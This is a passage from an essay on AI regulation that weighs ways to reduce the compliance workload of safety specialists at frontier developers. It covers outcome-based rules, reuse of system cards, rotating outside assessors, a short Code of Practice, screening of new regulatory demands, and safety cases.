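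The main drawback is that a company with poor practices may claim they are good enough. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' commercial incentives don't match the public interest, so their proposal depends on a strong regulator. They suggest that some officials could work permanently in developers' offices. With its current staff, the EU's AI Office would struggle to arrange that for every company it supervises.

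Moving to detailed rules also creates a second transition. If it took as much work as the first and came two years later, it would do four times as much temporary harm in the model with doubling risk. Regulators can keep the second transition small by requiring what the best companies already do. The weakest companies would then have to change the most, and they are where change is most useful.

Schuett and colleagues would prefer detailed rules sooner if proven safety measures already existed, or if outsiders could develop new ones as well as the companies can. Detailed rules would then bring benefits sooner and leave less room for legal dispute.

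### Less writing for the specialists

Two of Brundage's proposals would directly reduce the writing that safety staff do. The first is to let companies comply mainly through documents they already publish, such as system cards, and add only what is missing. This would save time from the first day with almost no loss of safety, as long as the documents contain the information the regulator needs. Companies may omit weaknesses that attackers could use from public reports, so the regulator would sometimes need a private supplement.

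The second is for outside assessors to join a company as "employees for a week" every few months and write the compliance report themselves. The assessors would get faster with practice, and the company's engineers could get on with their own work apart from answering questions. However, each visitor with deep access would be another person who could leak secrets.

The number of assessors needed may be manageable. Suppose five assessors visited each of eight companies for a week every three months, and each assessor spent another two weeks per visit preparing and writing. That would take 480 person-weeks a year, or about ten or eleven full-time people. But they would come from the same few hundred specialists who test new models, so some of the diversion of staff from other work would shift from developers to evaluators.

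Brundage also suggested that companies share some of the work, such as running anonymous reporting channels and rewarding outsiders who find security flaws. A small developer could then use a system that already worked, but a weakness in a shared system would affect everyone who used it.

### Screening new demands

The American nuclear regulator's review committee judged each proposal separately, so it could still approve too much work at once. An AI regulator could avoid that by estimating the total specialist hours that all its current demands require. Before adding another demand, it would have to drop or postpone a less useful one.

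Brundage proposed a simpler check for the Code of Practice, with a target length of under 50 pages and a yearly review in which drafters would have to justify certain rules or delete them. He also wanted updates every three months, and companies could keep following the previous version for three months after each update. That would give staff a predictable schedule, but a newly discovered danger could remain outside the rules for up to six months, because the next update could be three months away and companies would then have three more months to comply.

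If screening requires a long analysis of every new demand, it may also leave a serious problem unfixed while officials count the hours of work involved, as happened for years with some nuclear repairs. A regulator could exempt demands that address urgent dangers and review them afterwards.

### Safety cases

Compulsory safety cases would need more work at the start than most of these options. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the work of managing risk well, which is new only for companies that weren't already doing it, from the work of recording the evidence and turning it into an argument. Templates and shared guidance can reduce the recording and writing. The developer can also build the argument while training the model, instead of writing it all in the busy weeks before release.

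A safety case may improve safety sooner than a checklist, because the company has to explain why its evidence shows that the model is safe enough and may find a gap while doing so. The regulator can also accept new methods without rewriting the rule. But reviewing each case takes expert judgement, and a badly reviewed one can give false confidence. Fixed rules are usually cheaper for companies to follow and easier for outsiders to check.

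Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers write safety cases for the newest models, and that regulators turn the best practices in them into fixed rules for later models with similar abilities. Specialists could then spend most of their time on the models people understand least.

Regulators could start by requiring companies to submit safety cases without giving themselves the power to block a release. Companies would learn to write safety cases and regulators would learn to review them, and a slow review wouldn't delay a useful product. But during that period, a regulator that found a serious flaw in a company's argument couldn't use the review to stop the release.
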